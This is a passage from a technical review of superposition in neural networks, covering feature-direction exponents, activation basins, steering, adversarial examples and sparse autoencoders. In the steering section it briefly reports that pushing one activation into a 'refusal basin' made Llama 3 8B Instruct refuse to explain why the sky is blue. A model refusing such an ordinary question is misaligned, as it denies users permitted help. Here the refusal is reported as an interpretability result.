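response = *F*(Σ *cᵢ* |*wᵢ*·*v*|^*p*),

where *wᵢ* is a feature direction, *cᵢ* is the output's sensitivity to it, and *F* converts the sum into a response. At *p* = 2, two orthogonal features with sensitivities of 4 and 1 give sums of 4 and 1 for perturbations of length 1. Their equal mixture gives 2.5, so it has a larger effect than the second feature. If both sensitivities are 1, the sum is 1 in every direction and neither feature stands out.

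The same is true when the directions overlap. For three equally sensitive directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, the sum at *p* = 2 is 1.5 in every direction. In general, a sum with *p* = 2 can have at most *m* independent sensitive directions in *m* dimensions, so it cannot single out the larger number of features that superposition allows. A larger exponent avoids the problem. With two orthogonal features of sensitivity 1 and *p* = 4, the sum is 1 along either feature and 1/2 along their equal mixture.

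#### What the exponents were

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested three kinds of candidate feature. Contrastive directions are average differences in activations between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The study used 33 of them, covering 14 concepts, 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. SAE directions came from a published sparse autoencoder. MELBO directions came from a method that searches, without labelled examples, for directions with a large effect on a later layer.

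The controls were isotropic random directions, principal components (the directions in which activations vary most), and random-difference directions, which were made by applying the contrastive procedure to randomly paired texts. Random-difference directions reflect the same overall variation in activations as the contrastive ones but correspond to no particular concept.

| Type of direction | Median *p* | Mean *p* (95% confidence interval) | Extra length an equal mixture needs at the median |
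|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 4.6% |
| SAE | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.6% |
| Random-difference | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 0.3% |
| Isotropic random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 0.3% |
| Principal components | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | −0.5% |

The contrastive result is the strongest, with a confidence interval well above those of all three controls. The random-difference control makes covariance an unlikely explanation. The MELBO interval starts just above 2 and overlaps with the control intervals. The effect is small even for contrastive directions, where an equal mixture has to be about 5% longer than a single direction.

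The contrastive result also held in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across these models and other changes to the experiment, such as different layers, thresholds and output measures. As Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated contrastive directions in Gemma towards random ones, the median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

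#### A test with known features

Since nobody knows the true features of these language models, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also applied the method to a toy network designed by Dmitry Vaintrob. The network removes noise from inputs in which two features are active. It has 1,024 neurons and between 4,096 and 16,384 features, each connected to a random set of neurons with weights of +1 or −1. Each neuron applies the function tanh³, which suppresses small values. An input of 0.1 becomes 0.001, while an input of 1 becomes 0.44.

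In the toy model, the true feature directions had exponents between 3 and 3.4, which fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from the features. At a cosine similarity of about 0.8, the exponents were between 2.3 and 2.6. If contrastive directions only approximate the language model's true features, their exponent of 2.3 could therefore underestimate that of the true features. But the toy model's activation function suppresses small disturbances by design. The test shows that the method can detect such suppression, but doesn't show whether language models use the same mechanism.

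An exponent above 2 is also not enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

A later post, *Francisco Ferreira da Silva's Shortform*, describes applying the test to directions from the J-lens, an interpretability method from Anthropic, in Qwen3.6-27B. From the result, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim thought that these directions do not align with the model's features. That inference assumes every true feature has an exponent above 2, which nobody can yet check in a language model.

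### Basins around natural activations

The mixture experiment compared directions around a single activation. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) mapped larger parts of the space in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* by rotating activations through a full circle. They passed every point on the circle through one or more layers and measured norm growth, which is the length of the output divided by the length of the input, and speed, which is how quickly the output moves as the angle changes. A low speed means that the layers draw neighbouring points together.

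They compared natural activations from Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B with three kinds of synthetic activation:

| Synthetic activation | What it preserves from natural activations |
|---|---|
| Norm-matched | The mean and variance of their lengths |
| Shuffled | Each coordinate's values, but not which values occur together |
| Gaussian | The mean and all the covariances between coordinates |

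Natural, shuffled and Gaussian activations usually lay in a basin, a range of angles with modest norm growth between ranges with higher growth, but norm-matched activations did not. Natural activations often sat on a small peak inside the basin, which was faint or absent for shuffled and Gaussian activations. At many layers the synthetic activations became shorter, whereas natural activations generally become longer as they pass through a model.

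Norm growth alone could often distinguish natural activations from Gaussian ones. Finlayson and colleagues measured the separation with AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At each model's best layer, the score was 0.983 for Llama, 0.997 for OLMo and 0.965 for Qwen. It was much lower at some other layers, including 0.555 near the end of Llama and 0.478 in Qwen's last layer.

Speed along circles through two activations distinguished natural from synthetic activations after several layers, but speed around a single activation did not. A high-speed barrier separated two natural activations, while two synthetic activations usually shared one low-speed basin. A classifier based on the barrier's height scored between 0.938 and 0.996. The barriers resemble the boundaries between Janiak and colleagues' stable regions. Covariance cannot explain the barriers, because Gaussian activations have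 the same covariance as natural ones.

The norm growth of synthetic activations became closer to that of natural ones over later layers. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction, in which the model moves unusual activations towards regions where activations from natural text lie. In theories of superposition, error correction has a narrower meaning, which is restoring correct feature values. A synthetic activation has no such values to restore, and an activation could reach one of these regions while losing the information it carried.

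#### Using basins to steer a model

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If natural activations occupy separate basins, steering may work by moving an activation from one basin to another. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found basins for refusing and complying with requests. When they asked the model why the sky is blue, moving only the first activation of the response into the refusal basin was enough to make it refuse.

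They tested the idea on a larger scale by steering Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese. They subtracted the average activation for English Wikipedia articles from the average for Chinese ones and added the resulting vector to activations from English text. The main question was how strongly to apply this vector. Their adaptive method chose a strength for each activation by finding the point of lowest speed in the neighbouring basin. They compared it with the original vector, with a single strength tuned on 1,000 activations, and with an "oracle" that tried to find the best strength for each activation from the resulting output.

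| Method | Chinese output, Wikipedia | Chinese output, other web text | Other languages, Wikipedia | Other languages, other web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | 59.2% | 58.6% | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| Tuned strength | 68.1% | 74.8% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive strength | 69.1% | 77.9% | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Oracle | 79.1% | 82.4% | 4.4% | 3.9% |

The percentages are based on the most likely next token at 10,000 positions in each set of texts. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belonged to no particular language. Adaptive steering beat the tuned strength by a statistically significant margin on both sets. On Wikipedia, which also supplied the tuning data, the gain was one percentage point, or about 9% of the gap to the oracle. On other web text, it was about three points, or about 41% of the gap.

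Finlayson and colleagues predicted the improvement from the location of the basins, so the improvement is better evidence for the basins' role than a map alone. But adaptive steering was the only practical method in the comparison that chose a separate strength for each activation, and some of its advantage could come from that flexibility. Comparing it with another rule that does this would show how much the basins contribute.

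### Correction of interference or general damping

Plateaus could also result from general damping, in which later layers shrink any small disturbance regardless of what it represents. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that the component of an injected perturbation along its original direction decayed exponentially over later layers, while the perturbed residual stream moved back towards its unperturbed direction. The stream's direction would recover even without damping if later layers added the same contributions with and without the perturbation. For example, if the residual stream has length 10 and a perturbation of length 5 is added at right angles to it, the perturbed stream has a cosine of 0.89 with the original. If later layers then extend the original part to length 40, the cosine rises to 0.99 even though the perturbation still has length 5. The exponential decay is better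 evidence of damping, although some of the perturbation could have moved into other directions.

An experiment can separate feature-specific correction from damping only if it compares perturbations that differ in how well they match features but are otherwise alike. In the mixture experiment, uniform damping would give *p* = 2. Damping whose strength depended only on how much activations normally vary in each direction would also give *p* = 2, because the response would still be a sum of squares. The contrastive directions gave an exponent of 2.3 and the random-difference control gave about 2, which together are evidence against both of these simple kinds of damping.

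An exponent above 2 is much weaker evidence that the network is correcting interference, because a network without superposition can also have one. Suppose two features each have their own neuron, and a later layer ignores changes smaller than 1/3 in either neuron. A mixture of the two features then has no effect until one of its components reaches 1/3, which corresponds to the square boundary. The tests also used only a few dozen directions of each kind, far fewer than the residual stream has dimensions. They therefore do not show that a model favours more directions than it has dimensions, which is the part of the prediction specific to superposition.

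Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge another possibility. Natural activations might lie on a curved surface of lower dimension within the residual stream, and later layers might move nearby activations back towards it. This correction would depend on the shape of the surface around each activation and need not involve fixed feature directions. The basins that Finlayson and colleagues found fit either account.

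Another test is to weaken features that are already active. The rounding in Hänni and colleagues' correction layer would undo a small reduction. But according to Giglemiani and colleagues, Jack Lindsey found that dampening an active SAE direction changed a model's predictions almost as much as removing it. This result is hard to reconcile with rounding if the dampening was mild and SAE directions match the features that the model uses. Networks may still suppress small readings of inactive features without restoring weakened active ones.

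Researchers can run a more direct control in toy networks, where they choose how many features share each neuron. If a network with enough neurons to keep its features orthogonal had the same plateaus and exponents as a superposed one, those plateaus and exponents would not be evidence that a network corrects interference. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's toy model, the exponent was highest with the most features per neuron, which suggests that it is related to how densely features are packed. However, they also changed how many neurons each feature used as they added features, and they did not test the network with fewer than four features per neuron.

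## Perturbations chosen by an adversary

A random perturbation is unrelated to a network's features, but an adversary can choose a perturbation to change a particular readout. The best-known results are adversarial examples, such as an image that a classifier labels wrongly because of changes too small for a person to notice.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and a readout vector has length 1. A random perturbation typically shifts the readout by 1/√1,000 of the perturbation's length, or about 3%, because it is almost at right angles to the readout vector. A perturbation along the readout vector shifts the readout by the perturbation's full length. A random perturbation would need to be about 32 times as long to typically have the same effect. The earlier bound on the overlap of random directions implies that fewer than one in 200 million random perturbations shift the readout by even 20%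 of their length.

This gap exists in every kind of code. If each feature has a readout vector of length 1, an adversary who acts directly on the neurons can shift a single readout equally far in a localised, rotated or superposed code. But adversaries usually control a network's input rather than its neurons. Superposition matters when they can change feature values before a layer packs them together.

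### How small overlaps add up

In an orthogonal code, an adversary who can change only feature values has one way to raise a feature's reading by 0.5, which is to raise the feature itself by 0.5. The reading is then still correct. Under superposition, the adversary can raise the reading by changing other features instead. If the value of each other feature *j* changes by *δⱼ*, the reading of feature *i* shifts by

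Σ (*wᵢ*·*wⱼ*) *δⱼ*.

Suppose that 10,000 features share 1,000 neurons and that every overlap between two features has size 0.03. Changing one feature by 0.01 shifts the reading of any other by only 0.0003. If the adversary targets one feature and changes the other 9,999 by 0.01 each, matching the sign of each change to the sign of that feature's overlap with the target, the shifts add up to 3. With random signs, the shifts mostly cancel and typically total 0.03, even though both perturbations have length 1. With a detection threshold of 0.5, the adversary can make an absent feature look present by changing each of the others by about 0.0017.

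More generally, the largest shift that a change of length 1 in the feature values can cause is the length of *W*ᵀ*wᵢ*. This length equals √(*d*/*m*) when the directions have length 1 and cover the space evenly.

| Code for 10,000 features | Typical shift from a random change of length 1 | Largest shift from a chosen change of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal, 10,000 neurons | 0.01 | 1 |
| Superposed, 1,000 neurons | 0.03 | 3.2 |

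Superposition multiplies the shifts from both the random change and the chosen change by √10. In either code, the chosen change causes a shift 100 times as large as the random one, so superposition increases its shift by far more in absolute terms.

A network can learn negative biases that remove small amounts of interference. Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that this protection fails when an adversary coordinates enough small contributions to exceed the bias. They add that the features falsely activated in one layer become inputs to the next, where the same thing can happen again. But the calculation assumes that the adversary can change every feature value independently. Someone altering an image can change only its pixels, and the earlier layers determine which combinations of feature values those changes can produce.

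### Attacks on toy autoencoders

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea in their tied ReLU autoencoder. Its vulnerability to adversarial perturbations rose more than threefold as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per neuron.

Gorton and Lewis extended this experiment with 100 features and 20 neurons. They trained 30 models, varying the chance that a feature was active in the training data from 100% to 10%, since sparser features lead to more superposition. To count features per neuron, they divided the sum of the squared lengths of the feature directions by the number of neurons, which works because the direction of a represented feature has a length of about 1. They then perturbed each input by 10% of the average input length and compared each model's vulnerability with that of the model whose features were always active, which had no superposition.

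The correlation between vulnerability and features per neuron was about 0.99 with Elhage and colleagues' method, which calculates the best attack on each output feature and keeps the most damaging one. A close relationship is unsurprising in such a simple model, because the square of the largest shift in the formula above is proportional to *d*/*m*. Gorton and Lewis's main experiments used a more standard attack, which follows the gradient of the total reconstruction error. Vulnerability again rose overall with features per neuron, but it dipped where the features formed opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis have no firm explanation for the dip, but they suspect that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others with the same amount of superposition.

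In these comparisons, the models with more superposition also receive sparser inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should make a model harder to attack because fewer of its ReLUs are switched on, so the comparisons would understate the effect of superposition.

### A classifier with a known right answer

An adversarial example should change the network's answer without changing the correct answer. For images, a person has to judge whether the correct answer has changed. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an artificial task in which the correct answer can be calculated. Each class has its own group of inputs, and the correct class is the one whose inputs have the largest sum. A linear network compresses the inputs into a few neurons and then computes a score for each class. The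 researchers recalculate the correct class from the altered input, and an attack succeeds only if the network's answer changes while the correct class stays the same.

Let *v*ₐ and *v*ᵦ be the readout vectors for the scores of classes A and B. A perturbation *δ* of the input changes the activation vector by *Wδ*, so it raises B's score relative to A's by

(*v*ᵦ − *v*ₐ)·*Wδ* = *δ*·*W*ᵀ(*v*ᵦ − *v*ₐ).

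For *δ* of a given length, this is largest when *δ* points along *W*ᵀ(*v*ᵦ − *v*ₐ). The best attack therefore changes every input whose direction overlaps with the difference between the two readout vectors, including inputs that belong to other classes.

Stevinson and colleagues illustrate this with the three directions used earlier for French (1, 0), dog (0, 1) and question (0.71, 0.71). The best attack for making a French text look like one about a dog follows the difference (−1, 1). It lowers the French value and raises the dog value by equal amounts, but does not change the question value because the question direction is at right angles to the difference. If the question direction were (0.71, −0.71), the best attack would lower the question value by 1.41 times as much as the French value. A perturbation of the same length would then also move the two scores 41% further relative to each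 other. The two codes have the same number of features and neurons, and their overlaps have the same sizes, so a measure based only on these quantities would be the same for both.

The researchers compared this prediction with attacks from projected gradient descent. This standard method repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the network's error, while keeping the perturbation within a set size. The average cosine between the attacks and the predicted direction was 0.97 for six classes in two neurons, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 neurons and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 neurons, compared with about 0 for random directions. For the largest network, two attack methods that do not use exact gradients gave cosines of 0.79 and 0.55.

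This match is weaker evidence for superposition than it appears, because the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and a gradient-based attack on a linear network should find that direction whether or not the features overlap. Superposition does affect which inputs the attack changes. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others, attacks between the other classes left that class's inputs unchanged.

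Removing superposition is a better test. When the network had as many neurons as classes, it learned orthogonal directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any size tested. The researchers also measured robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly after an attack:

| Width of the network | One class per neuron | Two classes per neuron | Three classes per neuron | Four classes per neuron |
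|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neurons | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five neurons | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

With one class per neuron, robust accuracy is below 100% even though no attack succeeded. Robust accuracy can also fall because the network was already wrong or because a perturbation changed the correct class.

Within each row, adding classes to a fixed number of neurons increases superposition but also makes the task harder. Comparing the two rows separates these changes. Robust accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes in two neurons and 87.2% with ten classes in five neurons. The second network had more classes to distinguish but much less overlap between them, so the number of classes cannot explain its higher accuracy. The comparison does not separate the effect of the extra neurons from that of the reduced overlap, because the two change together when the number of classes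 is nearly fixed.

### Why attacks transfer between networks

An attack designed for one network often works on another trained separately. Stevinson and colleagues' formula offers an explanation. Two networks whose codes differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks, because rotation preserves the products in *W*ᵀ(*v*ᵦ − *v*ₐ).

To test this, the researchers varied the correlations in the training data. In one version, the inputs were independent. In a second, each class's inputs tended to be active with those of one partner class. In a third, the classes formed a ring, and neighbouring classes were often active together. The researchers trained ten networks on each version and compared the cosines between class directions in every pair of networks.

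| Correlations in the data | Similarity of two networks' geometry (six classes, two neurons) | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| Between paired classes | 0.47 | 33% |
| Around a ring | 0.92 | 98% |

Independent data allowed each network to arrange the classes differently, while the ring largely fixed their order. The result fits the theory well, but the networks also received different inputs in each version, which could have affected transfer in other ways.

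Similar data does not always lead to similar geometry. When Stevinson and colleagues fine-tuned an extensively pretrained image classifier on CIFAR-10, it reached nearly 100% accuracy, and the order of the classes varied randomly between runs. They suggest that the shared geometry of their other image classifiers came from the pairs of classes that were hard for the networks to distinguish.

### Image classifiers

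The same group trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, with a narrow linear layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they compared how much the perturbation changed each class's score with the change predicted from the overlaps between the classes' readout vectors. The comparison left out the original class and the attack's target class. The table shows the results for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

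| Neurons in the narrow layer | Correlation with prediction | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy with ordinary image damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

Stevinson and colleagues read the correlations as evidence that attacks exploit interference, but part of the pattern follows from the experiment's design. Class scores are weighted sums of the narrow layer's activations, so any attack that moves those activations roughly from one class's readout vector towards another's must also move the remaining scores as predicted. With only two neurons, the activations have few other directions in which to move. This objection applies less to a related experiment without a narrow layer. There, stronger weight decay reduced the number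 of principal components needed to explain 95% of the activations' variance from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

The accuracy figures limit how much the theory can explain. Widening the layer from two neurons to ten reduced the mean absolute cosine between class readout vectors from 0.61 to 0.12, yet accuracy under attack barely changed. The attack succeeded on about 80% of correctly classified images with two neurons and 85% with ten. Stevinson and colleagues point out that accuracy on blurred or noisy images improved with width, and conclude that reduced capacity is not the cause of the vulnerability. But removing most of the overlap between classes in the last layer did not make the network robust, although it had done so in the artificial task.

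The remaining vulnerability could come from superposition in earlier layers, where nobody has listed the features, or from something else. For example, many small input changes can add up to a large effect even without superposition. Suppose a network has a single feature, which adds up 1,000 pixel values with weights of 0.01 or −0.01. An adversary who changes every pixel by 0.05 in the right direction shifts the feature by 0.5. Stevinson and colleagues attribute this kind of explanation to earlier work by Goodfellow and others. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, and the artificial task supports this claim. How much of the vulnerability of ordinary deep networks comes from superposition remains unknown.

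### What adversarial training removes

Adversarial training adds attacked inputs to the training data and teaches the network to give the right answer for them. If superposition causes much of a network's vulnerability, we might expect this training to reduce superposition.

In Gorton and Lewis's toy models, adversarial training reduced superposition. At the same sparsity, adversarially trained models represented fewer features per neuron than ordinary ones. In the example they examined most closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary model as in the robust one. The robust models were also often harder to attack than one would expect from their remaining superposition.

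Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, examined which features such models give up. He used the same toy model but let 30 of the 100 features take values up to 6 and limited the other 70 to 0.2. He called the weak features non-robust, by analogy with image patterns that help a classifier but that a small perturbation can alter. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while the ordinary model dropped none at the two highest levels.

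The toy study's design made this outcome very likely, because the size of the attack depended on the average length of the inputs, which the strong features dominate. At a sparsity of 0.9, the attack is about five times as large as the highest value a weak feature can take. Elimadi accepts that the set-up only approximates the idea of non-robust features in classification.

He also reports that the dropped features had more harmful interference than the others, but this result is hard to interpret. His interference matrix is written as *WW*ᵀ, which has one row for each of the 20 neurons, whereas overlaps between features are in *W*ᵀ*W*, which has one row for each of the 100 features. The code may have used the right matrix, and the list of dropped features does not depend on which was used. Even with the right matrix, though, a feature counts as dropped when its direction is shorter than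 0.01, and you can tell little about how the network uses a feature from the angle of such a short direction.

Elimadi's explanation would also change what the toy results mean. If training removes weak features because they are easy to alter, the fall in superposition could be a side effect of robustness rather than its cause. Repeating the experiment with 100 neurons, so that no features need to overlap, would show whether interference affects which features training removes.

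### Counting effective features

To estimate superposition in trained networks, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, begin with a sparse autoencoder and add up how strongly each of its directions is active over many inputs. Dividing by the total for all directions gives each direction's share, *pᵢ*. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

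*F* = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*).

Four directions with equal shares give *F* = 4, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give about 2.6. Bereska and colleagues divide *F* by the number of neurons and treat a result above 1 as superposition. In 100 toy models, each with 20 features and five neurons, the measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the models' weights.

However, the measure does not use the angles between directions. Suppose that a layer of 100 neurons represents 200 features, ten of which account for 90% of the activity. If the shares are equal within each group, *F* is about 19, which suggests no superposition, although some of the 200 directions must overlap. The measure can also overestimate superposition, because *F* rises when the autoencoder splits one feature into several. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare networks rather than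 to count features.

They first applied it to dropout, in networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons trained on simple logical tasks. Dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to half, and the effect was larger in narrow networks. They attributed this to the redundancy described earlier, which could make neurons more polysemantic while superposition falls.

Adversarial training increased the number of effective features in some networks and reduced it in others. On image tasks with two classes, the number rose to as much as twice its original value, while on tasks with ten classes it fell by up to 60%. Networks with a single layer of eight neurons lost features on every task, and those with 512 neurons gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, a deeper image classifier, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 cut the number by up to half in early layers but raised it up to fourfold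 in later ones. The later layers showed no such rise when the network was a quarter as wide.

Bereska and colleagues propose that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, and that one without it has to drop some features. A simple case shows how extra features could help. If a classifier relies on one cue with value 1, a perturbation of length 0.5 can remove half of the evidence. If it adds four such cues together, the same perturbation can reduce the total from 4 to 3 at most, a loss of a quarter. The researchers did not identify any defensive features, and they report patterns that their account does not explain. In some networks, for example, mild adversarial training raised the feature count and stronger training lowered it below its starting level.

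These results contradict the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition, at least when superposition is measured by *F*. They are weaker evidence against the claim that interference creates vulnerability, because a network could represent more features with less overlap between the ones that determine its output.

### How far the measures explain the disagreement

Gorton and Lewis also studied ResNet-18 and drew the opposite conclusion. They trained sparse autoencoders on versions of the network that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, to resist attacks of different sizes. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately with the same number of active directions. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can think of no other explanation.

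Robust training might make activations vary along fewer directions without changing how much the features overlap. For example, activations that vary along only eight orthogonal directions can be rebuilt exactly from eight active directions, whatever the network did with its remaining dimensions.

In a second test, Gorton and Lewis compared clean and attacked images. In the last stage of the network, an attack with repeated steps raised the average number of active directions from 126 to 351, as they would expect if attacks work by activating many interfering features. But a weaker, one-step attack raised it only to 128. The larger increase could also have another cause, because an autoencoder may need more directions to describe any unusual activation.

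The studies use four different stand-ins for superposition:

| Measure | Where researchers used it | Does it measure overlap directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Total squared length of directions per neuron | Toy autoencoders | No |
| Average size of cosines between class readout vectors | Stevinson and colleagues' image classifiers | Yes, but only for classes |
| Autoencoder error with a fixed number of active directions | Gorton and Lewis's ResNet-18 | No |
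| Effective features per neuron | Bereska and colleagues' networks | No |

None of them is the packing degree, Shi and colleagues' term for the number of features per neuron that a given kind of decoder can recover to a stated accuracy.

The last two measures can rank the same two layers in opposite orders. Suppose each input to the first layer activates exactly one of 64 equally common directions, while every input to the second activates the same eight directions, with strengths that vary independently. An autoencoder limited to one active direction reconstructs the first layer perfectly and the second poorly, which would suggest less superposition in the first. But the first layer has 64 effective features and the second has eight, which would suggest more superposition in the first. If each layer has 64 neurons, neither needs its directions to overlap.

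The choice of measure could therefore explain much of the conflict over ResNet-18, but it can't explain all of it, because Bereska and colleagues found both increases and decreases with a single measure. Their spare-capacity explanation also fits Gorton and Lewis's results, because a toy model with 100 features and 20 neurons has little spare capacity, and distinguishing 1,000 classes requires more of a ResNet-18's capacity than distinguishing ten. Applying both measures to the same robust networks, on both datasets, would separate the effect of the measure from that of the task.

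## Finding unknown features in a trained network

The width requirements given earlier assume that we know the feature directions. In a trained network we don't know them, or even how many features there are, so researchers estimate directions from the network's activations. Besides interference and noise, a readout can then fail because it follows a direction the network does not use.

### Neurons, probes and sparse autoencoders

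The simplest approach treats each neuron as a candidate feature, which works to the extent that the code is localised. Shi and colleagues report that Gurnee and others found single neurons in the Pythia language models that detect French text. Deleting one such neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. In early layers, neurons that responded to a particular compound word also responded to unrelated phrases, but the sum of three neurons picked out one compound almost perfectly.

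A linear probe can use every neuron, but researchers have to name the property in advance and label examples of it. A probe also returns a readout vector, which can differ greatly from the feature direction. In the earlier example with French at (1, 0) and dog at (0.98, 0.17), the readout for French that cancels all interference is (1, −5.67), which has a cosine of only 0.17 with the French direction.

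Subtracting the average activation of other texts from that of French texts estimates the French direction, but only if French is uncorrelated with the other features. Suppose the French feature has direction (1, 0), the question feature has direction (0.71, 0.71), and 50% of French texts are questions but only 30% of other texts are. The difference is then (1.14, 0.14), because it includes a fifth of the question direction.

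A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few directions, needs no labels. Its units are called latents, to distinguish them from the features that they may or may not match. The encoder computes the value of each latent as

*zᵢ* = ReLU(*uᵢ*·*h* + *bᵢ*),

and the decoder rebuilds the activation vector as

*ĥ* = *c* + Σ *zᵢDᵢ*,

where *uᵢ*, *bᵢ*, *Dᵢ* and *c* are all learned. The encoder is the readout, and the decoder directions *Dᵢ* are the candidate feature directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the loss

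|*h* − *ĥ*|² + *λ* Σ *zᵢ*|*Dᵢ*|,

averaged over many activations. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most latents at zero. Including the length |*Dᵢ*| stops the SAE from avoiding the penalty with small latent values and long directions. Other versions keep only the *K* largest latents (TopK) or give each latent its own threshold (JumpReLU).

The penalty resembles basis pursuit, but the encoder applies one linear map and a threshold instead of searching, so it can misread features that are active together. With French at (1, 0), dog at (0, 1) and question at (0.71, 0.71), an encoder can read each feature correctly when it is the only one active and has value 1. For example, the question latent could use *u* = (2.41, 2.41) and *b* = −2.41. But a French question has the activation vector (1.71, 0.71), for which this latent returns 3.41 instead of 1.

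Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the activations' variance. One latent responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. The researchers chose the numbers of latents in advance, so these are not estimates of the number of features. In the largest SAE, about 65% of latents were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

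| Method | What researchers must supply | What they obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | Nothing beyond the network | The response of each neuron |
| Linear probe | A named property and labelled examples | A readout for that property |
| SAE | Unlabelled activations, a number of latents and a level of sparsity | Many candidate directions with their readouts |

SAEs are based on the assumptions, taken from the theory of superposition, that each feature adds a single direction to the activations, scaled by one number, and that few features are active at once. Training an SAE on one layer also relies on the feature existing within that layer. Even if all these assumptions are true, the loss might be lower for directions other than the ones the network uses.

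### Do people understand the directions better?

If learned directions match features better than neurons do, people should find the directions easier to recognise. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (*Local vs Distributed Representations*, 2024) tested this on ResNet50, an image classifier. They recruited 560 participants and analysed the answers of the 393 who passed their checks. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine that barely activated it. The participant then had to choose which of two more images belonged with the strongly activating ones, so guessing would be right half the time.

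Colin and colleagues found the directions with a matrix factorisation rather than an SAE. For each of 80 neurons, they took the 300 images that activated it most and expressed the layer's activations as sums of ten non-negative directions. They then chose the direction that was most often the strongest.

| Experiment | Correct for neurons | Correct for directions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 78.8% | 83.5% |
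| Weakly activating images matched by category where possible | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Ordinary images combined with synthetic ones | 74.1% | 80.0% |

All three differences were statistically significant. The advantage of directions grew with depth in each experiment, which fits the idea that neurons in deeper layers mix more complex patterns. Without matched categories, a participant might have succeeded by noticing that only one group contained monkeys.

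The researchers also removed each neuron or direction and measured how much the classifier's output fell. Removing a direction reduced the output more than removing a neuron, except in the first of the network's four blocks of layers. However, a direction involves many neurons, so removing it may take away more of the activation vector.

Colin and colleagues caution that their task measures whether a group of images looks coherent, which is only a loose proxy for understanding. The result also does not show that the features overlap, because orthogonal directions in a rotated code could have the same advantage over neurons.

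Earlier tests on words also favoured sparse codes. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people had to find the word that did not belong in a group. They were right 57% of the time for groups based on ordinary word vectors and 71% for groups based on sparse codes.

A recognisable pattern in the examples that most activate a direction is weak evidence that the direction is a feature. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Bolukbasi and others on BERT, a language model, in which annotators looked for patterns in the sentences that most activated a neuron or a random direction. They found one in 80% of cases for neurons and 82% for random directions, compared with 14% for random groups of sentences. Sentences close together in the activation space tend to be similar, so almost any direction can appear meaningful when judged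 by the sentences that most activate it.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when an SAE divides one feature among several latents. Makelov and others showed that splitting can lower the loss even when the data contain no further features. They drew points from two round clusters in 100 dimensions, where two latents are enough to identify a point's cluster. A dictionary of 1,000 random latents still had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two, because it could also describe each point's position within its cluster.

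Absorption occurs when a specific latent takes over part of a general one. Suppose that "mentions an animal" has the direction (1, 0) and "mentions a dog" has the direction (0, 1), and that every text about a dog also counts as mentioning an animal. A dog text then has the activation vector (1, 1). Two SAEs can rebuild every activation perfectly:

| | Correct latents | Absorbing latents |
|---|---|---|
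| Animal latent: encoder and decoder | (1, 0) and (1, 0) | (1, −1) and (1, 0) |
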